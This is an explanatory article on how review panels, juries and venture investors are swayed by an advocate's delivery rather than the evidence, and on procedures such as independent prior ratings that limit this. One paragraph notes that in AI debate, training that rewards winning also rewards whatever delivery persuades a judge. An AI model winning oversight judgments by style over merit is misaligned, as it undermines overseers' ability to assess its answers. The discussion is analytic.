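# Procedural safeguards that keep expert review panels from being swayed by persuasive advocates

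## What does it mean for a panel to be swayed?

An expert review panel is a group of people who hear or read a case and give a joint judgment on it. Governments use such panels to advise on new drugs and to rank research proposals, and investment firms use them to choose companies. A trial jury does similar work with lay members, and much of the experimental research on persuasion in panels comes from mock juries. In each setting an advocate argues for an outcome. The advocate may be a drug company, a founder, a lawyer, or a panel member who champions a proposal. An advocate may win because the evidence is good or because of delivery, which includes voice, face, warmth, confidence and wording. Organisations have tried several procedures to limit the influence of delivery. Members may rate a case before they meet, vote at the same moment, hear an appointed opponent, judge without knowing who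 the presenter is, or score against fixed criteria. Testing these procedures requires a definition of what they should prevent and a way to measure it.

### Four kinds of panel

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes advice on drugs and devices from committees of physicians, researchers, biostatisticians, and patient and consumer representatives (FDA, 2026). The company behind the product and the agency's staff present the evidence, and members of the public can speak at a hearing that normally gets at least 60 minutes. Committee members ask questions, discuss the case and vote, but the agency makes the final decision. Some votes are close and rest on little evidence. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July 2026 narrow majorities favoured letting specialised pharmacies make four peptides, although the agency had restricted them three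 years earlier over safety concerns and nobody had rigorously tested them for their supposed uses. The speakers' delivery could matter in a vote like that, but the count alone cannot show whether it did. Later events provide only a partial check on the committees, because a drug kept off the market does not build up a safety record there.

Grant panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) never hear from the applicant. At least three panel members write critiques and give preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). One of them then presents the application to the rest. *First-Level Peer Review*, a guide that one NIH institute had online in 2017, describes a discussion that generally lasts 10 to 15 minutes, during which the other members question the assigned reviewers and skim the application.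 So the advocate is a colleague, and many voters know the proposal mainly through that colleague's account. Every member scores, NIH averages the scores, and institute leaders decide what to fund. Panels usually discuss about half of the applications, but NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) cuts this to 30–35% in most meetings to cope with record numbers of applications. Researchers can count the papers that funded projects produce, but rejected projects often produce nothing to compare them with.

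In a jury trial, lawyers present each side and question the witnesses, including experts hired by the parties to explain technical matters. The jurors mostly listen, then deliberate in private and return a verdict. US criminal juries must agree unanimously to convict of a serious offence, but many civil juries don't have to be unanimous. Nobody can routinely check a verdict, because the truth seldom comes out later, except in the occasional exoneration. Interviewing jurors about what swayed them is not much help either. The Jury Expert, a journal for trial lawyers and consultants, points out that jurors can report only what they believe influenced them, and people are generally poor at knowing this. Researchers therefore prefer mock trials, in which they keep the testimony constant and change one feature of the witness.

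At venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, a single enthusiastic member usually finds a company, meets its managers and, if still impressed, brings it to the partners. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 investors for *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* and found that a firm considers about 100 companies for each investment it makes, meets the managers of 28 and reviews 10 among the partners. Procedures differ between firms. At the one that Fitzgerald and Ray (2025) studied from the inside for *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, staff first score written materials alone. Founders then present and answer questions, and the staff discuss what they heard and give individual scores, which are averaged. Of the four kinds of panel, venture capital panels get the clearest feedback, because companies visibly grow or fail,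 but the feedback is slow and dominated by a few enormous successes.

### Persuasion and sway

A panel is swayed when its judgment changes because of features of the advocate or the presentation that do not bear on the merits. Suppose a committee member distrusts a drug trial because many patients dropped out. A statistician then shows that the result holds even if every one of those patients did badly, and she changes her vote. Evidence persuaded her, and panels meet so that this can happen. She would have been swayed if she had changed her vote because the company's speaker seemed relaxed and sure of himself.

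It is hard to decide which features of a presentation bear on the merits. Investors openly judge the people as well as the business. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 47% of firms ranked the management team as the most important factor in choosing an investment, against 37% for all business-related factors together. A founder who cannot explain the product to investors may also struggle to explain it to customers, so an investor who marks down a halting pitch could be responding to a real weakness. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* (Younan and Martire, 2021) criticises earlier experiments in which the likeable version of an expert witness also admitted to limited certainty and possible error. Such admissions make a witness more pleasant, but they are also a mark of better expert evidence, so jurors who preferred that witness may have been responding to quality.

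Showing that a panel was swayed therefore means showing both that delivery affected its judgments and that delivery does not predict outcomes once the evidence is taken into account. Fitzgerald and Ray's data on a related question, whether investors favour founders who resemble them, illustrate this test. Judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or schooling scored the same company 8–11% higher at the first stage than other judges did. This alone proves little, because a judge with a similar background might know something useful about the founder. But these judges' scores also predicted the companies' later performance less well, which points to bias rather than insight.

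Mock trials can show that an expert's manner sways jurors, because experimenters can assign a warm or cold manner at random. But whether jurors in real courts would go wrong by trusting warm experts depends on whether those experts tend to be better, which mock trials can't show. Younan and Martire say there is no evidence that likeable experts give sounder testimony. That is a fair reason for concern, though weaker than a measured correlation of zero between the two.

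### Why people rely on cues

Psychologists' standard explanation of why delivery persuades people dates from the early 1980s, when Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, and separately Shelly Chaiken, proposed that people process a persuasive message in one of two ways. They may weigh its content, which requires both the ability to follow it and the motivation to try. When either is missing, they rely on cues that are easier to judge, such as the speaker's confidence or likeability, the number of arguments, or how other people in the room react.

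Joel Cooper and Isaac Neuhaus tested this directly in an experiment described in The Jury Expert. Mock jurors had to decide whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a plaintiff's cancer. Some heard an expert explain in plain words that PCBs caused liver disease and cancer in rats and mice. Others heard much the same findings in hard-to-follow terms such as "hepatomegalocytosis". All the jurors knew how much the expert earned for testifying, which the experimenters varied. Pay made a difference only to jurors who heard the technical version, who trusted the low-paid expert more.

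Cues are not the only influence on people's judgments. Younan and Martire cite a scale on which likeability, confidence, knowledge and trustworthiness together account for about 70% of the variation in how credible a witness seems, with likeability alone accounting for about 7%. Specialists should also need cues less than jurors do, at least within their specialty. But a panel covers more subjects than any one member knows well, and a grant reviewer who skims a proposal while a colleague describes it lacks time as well as knowledge.

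The same problem arises in AI debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less informed or less capable judge picks one. A human judge who cannot check the arguments may decide by how fluent and confident they sound, and training that rewards a system for winning will also reward whatever style of delivery persuades the judge.

### Where influence enters

Delivery can affect a panel's decision when the presenter addresses the members, when members influence one another, and when a rule turns their votes into a decision.

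An advocate can influence a panel without appearing before it. The NIH institute told applicants in *Scoring & Summary Statements* that reviewers assess the science but "are also influenced by the writing and appearance" of an application. Removing the live pitch therefore removes the effect of the presenter's voice and face, but not of the wording. Members of a drug committee are exposed to all three, and to an audience that may include patients who badly want the product approved.

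Panel members can be swayed by one another's arguments or merely by seeing one another's votes. A member who votes with earlier voters against his own assessment is herding. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) cites research on this kind of "momentum" as a reason for members to vote simultaneously. On grant panels, herding can start earlier. In a mock meeting that NIH staged to show how its reviews work, the assigned reviewers announce their preliminary scores before anyone describes the application, so the other members hear the scores before the reasons for them. NIH staff look for a reviewer whose scores are out of line with the others and alert the chair, and chairs learn to draw in other members when a discussion becomes one-sided. NIH also stresses that all reviewers score independently at the end. This keeps a member from copying a neighbour's final score,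 but it cannot undo a forceful colleague's influence during the discussion. Only an independent prior rating, which each member records alone before the presentation or discussion, preserves a judgment from before the influence began.

The rule for combining votes determines how many members an advocate has to win over. If one member of a 20-person grant panel changes their score by three points, the panel's average changes by 0.15. At many venture firms, by contrast, one partner's support can be enough. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 35 large venture firms and found that 60% let a single partner push through an investment in a company at the earliest stage, whatever the other partners think. Another 30% allow it unless someone vetoes it.

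The voting rule strongly affects how much a pitch can change the firm's decision. Suppose five partners vote separately on a weak company, and a polished pitch raises each partner's chance of voting yes from 10% to 20%. If one yes is enough, the chance that the firm invests rises from 41% to 67%. If the firm requires a majority, it rises from about 1% to about 6%. The majority rule protects the firm well here because the partners make their mistakes independently. It would protect the firm much less if the pitch misled most of them for the same reason.

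Firms that rely on a champion accept this risk to catch rare successes. In a numerical example by Malenko and colleagues, a fund with five partners and 25 investments has a 55.7% chance of at least one tenfold return under the champion rule, compared with 20.2% under majority voting. The advantage depends on partners being honest about their beliefs, and in the model it disappears when they have strong private reasons to push pet projects.

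### The signed shift

Comparing studies of such different panels requires a common measure of how far a persuasive device sways judges. One such measure is the signed shift, which is the change in the share of judges who choose a side when that side gets the device, whether or not the side is right.

Suppose judges hear a dispute between sides A and B. When A has the polished speaker, 60% choose A. When B has the polished speaker, 44% choose A. The gap is 16 points, but moving the speaker from B to A both removes an advantage from B and gives one to A. The shift is therefore half the difference:

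signed shift = (60 − 44) / 2 = 8 percentage points

If polish helps both sides equally, 52% would choose A with no polished speaker on either side.

A change in accuracy is a different quantity, because it depends on which side has the good speaker. If A is the correct answer in the same example, the judges' accuracy varies as follows.

| How often the correct side has the polished speaker | Judges who are right | Change from 52% |
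|---|---|---|
| Always | 60% | +8 points |
| Three times in four | 56% | +4 points |
| Half the time | 52% | 0 |
| Never | 44% | −8 points |

In general, if the correct side has the polished speaker in a fraction *q* of cases, accuracy changes by the signed shift multiplied by (2*q* − 1). The judges are equally susceptible in every row. An experimenter who gave each side the better speaker equally often and reported only accuracy would find no effect, even though the speaker moved 8 in every 100 judges each time. Accuracy can also rise without a signed shift, for instance if both sides get more time to explain their evidence.

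Halving the difference doesn't show whether good delivery helps or bad delivery hurts. That requires a neutral condition, which Younan and Martire included in their second experiment. Across their two studies, mock jurors found the dislikeable expert less persuasive than either the neutral or the likeable one, a pattern the researchers call a penalty. A panel with this tendency would sometimes reject a sound case because an awkward person presented it, which also counts as being swayed.

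## Do investors fund the better company or the better performance?

Venture investors say they look for passion in founders. To test whether this serves them well, Hu and Ma (2021, *Persuading Investors*) measured how founders delivered their pitches, which founders got funded, and how the funded companies did afterwards. Most studies of delivery have no record of later outcomes, so they can't show whether judges who respond to a confident speaker are being swayed or judging well.

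### Delivery and funding in 1,139 pitches

The pitches came from companies that applied to five American accelerators, including Y Combinator and Techstars, between 2010 and 2019. An accelerator gives very young companies a small investment and some months of help. Each accelerator offers the same sum, between $20,000 and $150,000, to every company it accepts in a given year, so it decides only whether to invest. Applicants posted a short video about themselves and their idea on a public site such as YouTube. Hu and Ma found 1,139 of these videos, with a median length of 68 seconds. The accelerators had funded 8.5% of the companies.

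Software took ten images a second from each video and estimated how happy, sad, angry, fearful or disgusted the faces looked. Other programs rated the voices for excitement and positive feeling, and turned the speech into text so that Hu and Ma could count words associated with warmth, ability, and good or bad news. They then combined these measurements into a single score, using a standard method for finding the weighted sum on which the videos differ most. They describe a high score as a positive, passionate and warm pitch, but the score mostly measures the voice, since vocal excitement and vocal positivity have loadings of 0.91 and 0.88, against 0.08 for a happy face and 0.06 for warm words. When online raters judged which of two videos was more positive, their answers matched the software's result about 89.5% of the time.

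A pitch one standard deviation more positive was three percentage points more likely to be funded, about a third of the average rate. The accelerators funded 12.3% of the most positive fifth of pitches and 6.1% of the least positive fifth. Faces and words also predicted funding when Hu and Ma analysed them separately. According to the business school UBC Sauder (2025), ten more seconds of smiling in a one-minute video goes with a 15% higher chance of funding, or a little over one percentage point at these accelerators. Founders who used more words about their own ability did worse, which is odd if investors are looking for able founders, although a word count does not distinguish a proven record from boasting.

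Better founders may also pitch better. When Hu and Ma accounted for the founders' education, work history and start-up experience, the three-point difference fell only to 2.6 points. They calculated that, to explain the rest, unmeasured differences between companies would have to matter about six times as much as the measured ones under their main assumptions, and 1.7 times as much under the harshest. This is less reassuring if the measured differences matter little, and they cover only the founders and the video, not the product's customers or revenue. A founder whose product is already selling has good reason to sound excited, and the accelerator may have funded the company because of those sales.

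The sample could also be biased if successful founders leave good pitches online and unsuccessful ones delete theirs. Hu and Ma followed 527 recent videos and found that 126 had disappeared by March 2020, but neither delivery nor funding predicted which ones. They could not check videos that founders had never made public.

Investors held teams of women and teams of men to different standards of delivery. Among teams of women, a one-standard-deviation difference in positivity went with a 17-percentage-point difference in the chance of funding, compared with 1.8 points among teams of men. When Hu and Ma analyse both groups together, the association is about four times as strong for women, rather than nine, and the difference between the groups is only borderline significant. In mixed teams, the women's delivery had no clear relationship with funding. If investors were using enthusiasm purely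 as a sign of a good company, they would need some reason to think it a far better sign when women pitch without men.

### What happened to the funded companies

Among companies that had received early-stage funding by 2017, Hu and Ma found that those with more positive pitches were doing worse by July 2019. A pitch one standard deviation more positive was associated with roughly 15% fewer employees, an 8.9-point lower chance of raising more venture capital, and a 4.3-point lower chance of still having a working website. These estimates come from only 132 to 174 companies, but all three show worse outcomes. If positive delivery were a sign of quality, the companies with positive pitches should have done at least as well as the others. The fundraising result is especially hard to reconcile with that explanation, because later investors also meet the founders and would have favoured the same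 companies if they liked positive delivery too.

Hu and Ma think investors set a lower bar for enthusiastic founders. A subdued founder then gets money only if the company is exceptionally promising, so the subdued founders who are funded go on to do better than the enthusiastic ones. Hu and Ma don't conclude that enthusiasm itself harms a business.

This is a plausible reading, but an investor who sets the same bar for everyone can produce the same pattern. Suppose an investor funds any company with at least a 20% chance of success, and judges those chances correctly:

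| Applicants | Chance of success | Funded? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with enthusiastic founders | 22% each | All |
| 90 with subdued founders | 5% each | None |
| 10 with subdued founders | 40% each | All |

The funded companies with enthusiastic founders succeed 22% of the time and those with subdued founders 40% of the time, even though the investor has made no mistake. Among applicants, enthusiasm was actually a good sign, since the average subdued founder had only an 8.5% chance of success. The difference arises because the subdued group contained a few excellent companies and many poor ones. Hu and Ma acknowledge that their interpretation depends on how quality is distributed in the two groups. Comparing companies that barely got funding would be a better test, as would comparing the survival of all applicants. The researchers recorded whether each of the 1,139 companies still had a working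 website, but their performance analysis uses only funded companies.

Hu and Ma also have little evidence on the rare companies that make a venture fund rich, because few companies in their sample had been sold or listed on a stock market by 2019. When they looked at the top tenth by funding or employment, the relationship with positive delivery was negative or too noisy to interpret. Backing enthusiastic founders might worsen the typical investment and still be profitable overall, if such founders also build more of these rare companies.

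Even with these doubts, the study is better evidence that investors were swayed than a study showing only that they like passion would be. The companies that delivery helped did worse, and anyone who thinks the investors were using delivery wisely needs something like the uneven distribution in the table to explain why.

### Mistaken beliefs or taste

Investors may favour a positive founder because they wrongly expect the company to succeed, or because they enjoy backing such people whatever the company's prospects. Hu and Ma tried to separate these explanations in an experiment with 102 master's students at Yale's business school who had all taken a course on financing start-ups. Each student watched ten videos, chosen at random from 62 from the same programme. For each company, they said whether they would invest and estimated its chance of survival. They earned points for picking companies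 that had done well and for accurate estimates.

Students were 12.5 percentage points more likely to invest when a pitch was one standard deviation more positive. They also rated the company's chance of survival two points higher, compared with an average of 31%. Among pitches that students considered equally promising, the more positive ones still had a 6.7-point advantage, which Hu and Ma attribute to taste.

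They conclude that inaccurate beliefs account for 82% of the bias and taste for 18%. Students expected positive companies to survive slightly more often (+2.0 points), but among funded companies the positive ones had survived less often (−11.7 points), so the students' expectations were off by 13.7 points. Each extra point of expected survival raised investment by about 2.2 points, so this error accounted for about 30 points of investment, compared with 6.7 for taste.

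Delivery moved the students' beliefs by only two points, which at the same rate corresponds to about 4.4 points of investment, compared with 6.7 points from taste. By that reckoning, beliefs explain roughly 40% of delivery's effect on the students' choices and taste explains 60%. Hu and Ma's 82% instead measures how far the students were from investors who already knew that positive companies would fail more often. Most of that gap comes from the survival data, which have the selection problem described above. The split between beliefs and taste matters for choosing a remedy, because showing investors the records of past companies could correct a mistaken belief but would do little about a taste.

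### Silent video, sound and text

Chia-Jung Tsay, a management professor, gave people pitches as silent video, audio or text and asked them to identify the ones that investors had chosen. If people could do this from the silent video but not from the words, the investors' choices must have depended more on what they saw than on what they heard. According to the Wisconsin School of Business's *Entrepreneurs Need Stage Presence* (2021), Tsay found that the visual performance influenced investors more than the content did.

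The method doesn't fully support that conclusion. A correct guess shows that something visible goes along with the investors' choice, but not that the investors used it. Founders with strong companies may look assured on stage, so a viewer could guess the investors' choices with the sound off even if the investors had considered only sales figures. Tsay says that stage presence may also reflect preparation and commitment, which an investor has good reason to value. And a correct guess only matches the investors' choice, which may have been a bad one.

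Tsay had used the method earlier on music competitions, where its record is mixed. People who saw six-second clips of the finalists could pick the winners only when the clips were silent. Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, replicated the result but concluded that it holds only under limited conditions, although Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) argue that the same data allow other readings. A later experiment, described in AlphaGalileo's *Evaluating Music Beyond Sound*, found no overall advantage for silent video. Musicians who specialised in the relevant kind of music judged better by sound, while other musicians did better with the silent video. If investors resemble musicians in this respect, those who know an industry well should depend less on how a founder looks, and giving them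 a transcript would neither help nor hurt them much.

### The same pitch from different presenters

Investors may favor better speakers because better companies have them. An experiment can rule out this explanation by keeping the script constant and varying the presenter. *Investors Prefer Entrepreneurial Ventures Pitched by Attractive Men* (2014) combined data from three American pitch competitions with two experiments. Investors preferred pitches by men to pitches by women even when the content was identical, and attractive men did best. However, this result concerns who is speaking more than how they speak.

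The evidence on charisma is less consistent. Battan (2025), in *Charisma and impulsivity in the venture pitch persuasion process*, hired a trained actor to deliver the same script with either high or low charisma. A second experiment replaced the script with a version written by AI. Charisma affected funding decisions when people thought the pitch came from a human. When they thought AI had written it, they liked it less and were less likely to fund it, and the charismatic version lost its advantage. Not all the results matched the predictions, but they suggest that charisma persuades partly because people take it as a sign of the founder's own commitment, and that they lose interest once they suspect someone or something else produced it.

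In *Charisma in Entrepreneurial Pitching*, Bekbergenova, Schmid Mast and Antonakis showed 558 online participants a computer-generated founder pitching a company called Foodfix. They varied the founder's gender and how charismatic the words and delivery were, but none of this changed how much market potential participants saw in the company. The researchers raise the possibility that an artificial presenter is too unconvincing to have the usual effect. But in a companion study with 275 participants, half the conditions used a real man, who tried to persuade people to contribute money to a common pool. Participants noticed his charisma, and that of his virtual counterpart, but it did not make them any more persuaded.

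These null results are hard to compare with the accelerator data because online participants rated a company's potential, while accelerators choose a few companies out of many. A modest effect would also be easy to miss. If 558 people split into two equal groups made yes-or-no decisions at the accelerators' funding rate, a true difference of three percentage points would reach statistical significance only about one time in five. Ratings are more sensitive than yes-or-no decisions, so the null result is evidence against a large effect of charisma on what people think of a company.

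Investors may also distrust a show of emotion. In interviews described in National Mortgage Professional's *Entrepreneurs Should Emphasize Expertise Over Enthusiasm*, investors said they often see emotional pitches as attempts to manage their impressions. The researchers then had 1,811 potential investors look at 182 videos from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and concluded that pitches work better with less emotion. This is nearly the opposite of what Hu and Ma found. The two teams measured delivery differently, which may explain part of the conflict, since a lively voice in a one-minute video need not come across as emotional.

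Pitch training could provide a cleaner test with real money. If researchers offered training to a random half of a group of founders, the two halves would have equally good companies on average, so any difference in funding would come from the training. The trainers would have to leave the content of the pitches alone, because a coach who persuades a founder to mention last year's sales has improved the evidence as well as the delivery.

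### When one partner can say yes

Among the large firms surveyed by Malenko and colleagues, 60% use a pure champion rule for seed investments, the earliest stage, but only 20% use one for the next stage. The share is lower still for mature companies, where firms usually want a majority or unanimity. Champions have even more power at the seed stage than the formal rules suggest. Ninety per cent of the firms said that one enthusiastic partner is enough to bring the others round, whatever the rule. The committees had about ten members on average, so a founder may be able to secure an investment by winning over a tenth of the panel.

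The firms say they use a champion rule to catch unusual winners, according to *Catching outliers*, the later version of the study by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues. The researchers' model shows how this could work. A company's value is the sum of several characteristics, such as its technology, its market and its managers, and each partner can judge only one of them. Suppose that funding a company costs 10, and that its five characteristics are worth 60, 0, −1, −2 and −2. The company is worth 55, but four of the five partners see no value in the characteristic they judge. A majority vote would therefore reject it, while a champion rule would accept it.

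Such lopsided companies matter if the values have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. A very high total then usually comes from one very high value. Under a bell curve, a company worth 55 would more often have five characteristics worth about 11 each. Every partner would vote for it, so the champion rule would lose its advantage.

Data on returns support the idea that seed investments have heavier tails. Malenko and colleagues examined 8,603 investments with known returns. At least three-quarters of seed investments returned nothing, while the top 1% returned about 125 times the money invested or more. For investments in the third major round of funding or later, the top 1% returned about 20 times or more. One seed investment that returns 125 times its cost covers the losses on 124 investments of the same size that return nothing,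 so a fund can afford many mistaken champions if the rule also brings it one such company. Profits are similarly concentrated among investors. In *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) found that 5% of venture capitalists generated about 90% of the profits on the investments studied.

The fund still has a limited number of investments to make, and each weak company with a charming founder takes the place of another. In the model, a careful partner guards against this by asking what it would mean for their own vote to be decisive. Under the champion rule, it is decisive only when every other partner has voted no, which is bad news about the characteristics that the others can see. The partner should therefore vote yes only if

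value of the characteristic I see + expected value of the others, given that everyone else votes no ≥ cost

If the four no votes imply that the other characteristics are worth −1 each on average, a partner needs to see at least 14 to justify spending 10. So champions should be harder to convince than members of a majority, who are partly reassured by the colleagues voting with them.

A persuasive pitch can defeat this safeguard. The model assumes that each partner accurately judges the characteristic they observe, so it doesn't account for a founder who makes a 5 look like a 20. It does account for partners who trust their own impressions too much relative to their colleagues', out of overconfidence or career concerns. If partners consider almost nothing but their own impressions, requiring more votes gives better returns. The model also assumes that the partners' impressions are independent,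 which the researchers say exaggerates the champion rule's advantage. They base their case on survey answers, the spread of returns and this model, and do not compare the profits of firms that use different rules.

Hu and Ma's results cannot settle the matter either, because they could not measure the rare, very large successes that justify the champion rule. Champions also differ greatly in skill, so a firm that gives every partner the same power to approve a deal also gives it to poor judges. Jackson and Strebulaev found that only 38% of venture capitalists with any investments had ever had a successful one, whereas those with five successes were 47% more likely than average to succeed with the next. Part of that record may reflect access to better companies, since investors who narrowly made a well-known annual ranking did better afterwards than those who narrowly missed it.

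A firm could keep the champion rule but let partners champion a company only if they had rated it highly on paper before meeting the founder. Partners could still decide against a company after hearing the pitch, but the pitch could not turn a doubtful partner into a champion. The firm would, however, miss companies whose real strengths become clear only when the founder explains them.

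## Are jurors swayed by likeable witnesses and skilled lawyers?

In mock trials, researchers assign an expert's manner at random, so they can separate its effect from the strength of the case. This is harder with founders' pitches, where better ventures may also be better presented. The experiments show that jurors find an expert less credible when he is rude or nervous, but it is much less clear that his manner changes their verdict. In real courts, the choice of defence lawyer clearly affects what happens to defendants, but much of the difference may arise before any jury hears the case.

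### Likeability against quality

Younan and Martire asked mock jurors to choose between death and life in prison for a convicted murderer, after a psychologist testified for the prosecution that the man would probably be violent again. In the strong version of the evidence, the expert had assessed violence risk for 14 years, had interviewed the defendant for 15 hours and had used a validated method. In the weak version, he was a psychotherapist with two years' experience who had spent 30 minutes with the defendant and altered the method to suit himself. In both versions, the expert was either modest and friendly or condescending, boasting and complaining that questions were repetitive. The 218 people in the first study read a transcript. Most of the 238 in the second watched a video about five minutes long before reading further testimony.

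Jurors rated the expert's credibility and the value and weight of his evidence, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a persuasiveness score from 0 to 100.

| Expert | Persuasiveness, first study | Chose death, first study | Persuasiveness, second study | Chose death, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, likeable | 84.5 | 34.5% | 80.6 | 27.3% |
| Strong evidence, dislikeable | 72.8 | 43.9% | 69.1 | 21.6% |
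| Weak evidence, likeable | 62.7 | 22.0% | 66.9 | 29.5% |
| Weak evidence, dislikeable | 47.9 | 26.8% | 53.2 | 27.0% |

A dislikeable manner lowered the expert's persuasiveness by about 13 points in both studies, with similar drops for strong and weak evidence. Weak evidence lowered it by 23 points in the first study and 15 in the second. Jurors therefore gave more weight to the quality of the evidence than to the expert's manner, but in the second study a rude expert with strong evidence scored only two points higher than a pleasant one with weak evidence.

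In the second study, the neutral expert was about as persuasive as the likeable one. But jurors rated these two experts almost equally likeable, at 38 and 40 out of 50, compared with 22.5 for the dislikeable expert, so the result doesn't show that likeability has no effect. Jurors assigned to the neutral expert also read a transcript, while the others watched a video, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the expert's manner from that of the format.

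The sentences did not follow that pattern. The expert's testimony favoured death, so if his manner swayed jurors, the likeable version should have produced more death sentences. Across both studies, 28.5% of jurors chose death after the likeable expert and 31.0% after the dislikeable one. With about 190 jurors in each group, the data are compatible with likeability changing the share choosing death by anything from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 7. They rule out a large gain for the prosecution, but not a gain of five points, which would still matter in a close case.

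### Confidence and knowledge

Jurors also find an expert less credible when he seems unsure of himself. Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009), in *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, showed each of 299 students one of three filmed versions of similar testimony. The unconfident expert had a quivering voice and asked for questions to be repeated, the moderately confident one spoke steadily and was "reasonably certain", and the highly confident one spoke loudly and fast and was "certain". The version students saw accounted for about half of the variation in their credibility ratings, mostly because the unconfident expert scored low. The moderately confident expert scored only about a third of a standard deviation higher than the highly confident one.

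The students saw the third expert as less likeable and less trustworthy than the second, but not as significantly more confident, so the result does not establish that experts can be too confident. They may have disliked his loud, hurried speech, which has no bearing on the merits of his testimony, or they may have reasoned that nobody can be certain about a man's future violence.

Showing more knowledge may make an expert witness less likeable. For *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, Parrott and colleagues (2015) showed 136 students videos of real forensic psychologists giving more or less knowledgeable testimony. The less knowledgeable expert scored 39.6 out of 50 for likeability, compared with 35.6 for the more knowledgeable one. This difference was moderate, at about half a standard deviation, but not significant at the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set for these comparisons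 (p = 0.020). The knowledgeable expert also said that as far as he knew he had never been wrong, so students may have objected to arrogance rather than knowledge. The expert's level of knowledge did not significantly affect the sentence or how dangerous students thought the defendant was.

Neal, Guadagno and colleagues had earlier varied an expert's likeability and knowledge together in a study of 265 students, *Warmth and Competence on the Witness Stand* (2012). Experts high in both scored 8.14 out of 10 for credibility, and those low in both scored 6.22. Again, neither the sentences the students gave nor their agreement with the expert differed significantly.

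### Resistance or weak measurement?

One explanation for this pattern is that jurors notice when an expert is unpleasant, and say so when asked, but set this aside when they decide whether to sentence a defendant to death. The other is that the expert's manner does affect their decisions, but the experiments measured those decisions too crudely to detect the effect.

A yes-or-no sentencing decision provides much less information than a score out of 100. If likeability changed the share of death sentences by ten percentage points, Younan and Martire's first study would have had only about one chance in three of finding a significant effect. Many jurors were also unlikely to change their minds whatever the expert did. Just over half of those in the second study opposed the death penalty, and in the experiment by Cramer and colleagues, support for it predicted sentences. But crude measurement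 cannot explain every failure to find an effect, because Neal and Parrott's teams used graded scales for both the sentence and the risk of violence and found no effect on either.

A better check is whether jurors' sentences changed with something that should matter, such as the quality of the evidence. If jurors treat a 15-hour interview the same as a 30-minute one, ignoring rudeness too is no sign of good judgment. Younan and Martire report no significant effect of evidence quality on sentences in either study, but their figure for the first study compares strong and weak evidence only among jurors who had the likeable expert. When the likeable and dislikeable groups are combined, 39% of jurors chose death after strong evidence and 25% after weak evidence, a difference that chance would produce only about one time in 50. So jurors in that study did respond to quality, and they chose death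 slightly more often with the dislikeable expert than with the likeable one, which looks like resistance to the expert's manner. In the second study, 27% chose death after strong evidence and 26% after weak evidence, so we can't tell whether jurors were resisting the expert's manner or ignoring the expert altogether.

In both studies, jurors who found the expert more persuasive were more likely to choose death. If his persuasiveness led them to that choice, a 13-point gain in persuasiveness should have raised the share of death sentences by roughly 14 points in the first study and 8 in the second. Instead, the share fell by 7 points in the first and rose by 4 in the second. The gap between the predicted and actual results could be due to chance in the second study, but it is large in the first. Some of the link probably exists because jurors who already favoured a death sentence gave high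 marks to the expert who supported it.

Cramer and colleagues found something similar when students rated the expert. Students who thought him trustworthy and knowledgeable were more willing to recommend death, but once the researchers took those ratings into account, his rated likeability and confidence did not help predict that willingness. This analysis compares students who formed different impressions, so it does not test whether the confident version of the expert led to harsher sentences.

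Overall, the experiments suggest that manner doesn't have a large effect on jurors, but they don't rule out a small one. This is less reassuring for panels that decide by rating. A grant panel averages its members' scores, so a shift that disappears when a juror has to choose between two sentences could still affect the panel's result.

### When jurors cannot follow the evidence

The testimony in the likeability experiments was fairly easy to understand. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) tested whether an expert's credentials matter more when testimony is hard to understand. Their case was a dispute over PCBs and cancer, which Cooper and Neuhaus later used to study experts' pay. Fifty-four adults watched an hour-long video in which the plaintiff's expert had either degrees from famous universities and 45 articles, or a more ordinary career. He spoke either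 plainly or in dense jargon, and four graduate students in molecular biology confirmed that both versions conveyed the same information. The defence's expert was always eminent and always used jargon.

When the plaintiff's expert used jargon, 91% of jurors found for the plaintiff if he was eminent and 64% if he was not. When he spoke plainly, the figures were 64% and 83%. Jurors also estimated the chance that PCBs had caused the cancer. After testimony full of jargon, their estimates averaged 96% with the eminent expert and 49% with the ordinary one. After plain testimony, the averages were 53% and 70%.

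This fits the theory that people fall back on cues when they cannot weigh the content, but the verdicts are weaker evidence than Cooper and colleagues suggest. They report a p-value of 0.001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but the groups had only 12 and 16 people, and the same test on groups of that size gives about 0.18. The probability estimates are better evidence because the 47-point gap is very large. However, the researchers assigned 19 small groups to the conditions rather than 54 individuals, so chance differences are somewhat more likely than their statistics assume.

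The eminent expert was also more persuasive with jargon than without it, although experts are usually advised to avoid it. Cooper and colleagues tentatively suggest that impressive credentials followed by impressive language made jurors stop examining the argument. If so, an expert with strong credentials and a weak case has a reason to use jargon.

A juror who can't follow either scientist may do better by trusting the one with better credentials than by guessing. But eminent experts appear on both sides of many cases, and the side with more money can usually hire the more eminent one. In such cases, credentials reflect the client's budget more than the science. Plain language therefore seems a better remedy than asking jurors to ignore credentials, since it lets them use the evidence itself.

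### From short videos to a jury room

All four experiments on likeability, confidence and knowledge used versions of the same script, in which an expert testified for the prosecution about whether a convicted murderer would be violent in future. The experiments' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the cases had differed. A death sentence is a moral choice as well as a judgment of fact, so an expert's manner may matter more in a dispute over whether a chemical caused an illness or a doctor was careless.

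The trials were also short. A juror who has watched one expert for five minutes may remember his smile better than a juror who has heard several witnesses over two weeks. But a long trial also contains more technical material and tires people, and both should make them rely more on cues. Real jurors usually hear cross-examination and often a rival expert, but according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, these only sometimes help jurors see flaws in the research. Instructions from the judge are another possible protection.

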